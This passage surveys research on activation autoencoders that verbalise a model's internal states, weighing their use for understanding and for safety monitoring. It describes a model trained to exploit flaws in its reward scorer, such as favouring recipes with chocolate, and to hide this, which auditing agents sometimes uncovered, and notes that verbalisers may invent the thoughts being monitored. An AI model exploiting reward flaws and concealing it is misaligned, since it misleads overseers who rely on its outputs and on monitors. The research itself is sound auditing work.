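*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that autoencoders of this kind don't provide understanding, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence. It argues that they don't provide reliable monitoring either, because the verbaliser can make up the thoughts that someone is trying to monitor. The essay says researchers should commit either to understanding models or to improving measured safety, since tools that attempt both tend to be kept only if they beat simpler methods on the measurements.

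Some evidence supports the complaint about control. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods that read activations, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether an autoencoder's texts could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither their improvements nor longer training helped much. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, reading a single activation could not replace an intervention.

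The defence is that a partial reading can be useful before anyone has a full explanation, which is in line with Google DeepMind's case for proxy tasks. Some results are encouraging. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge when a book was written, how old a blogger was, or what an essayist's native language was. It was usually more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the original text, so the descriptions contained knowledge that it could not report directly. The advantage may be smaller for stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone.

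Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested agents on a more realistic task, finding out why a model was misbehaving. Other researchers had trained the model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, and to hide this. The model had learned of these flaws from documents about a fictional Oxford study. Agents that could read its activations through an autoencoder sometimes discovered this goal without seeing any of the training data. The researchers had not seen earlier tools do this reliably. Agents that could search the part of the data containing the fictional study did well without the autoencoder and no better with it.
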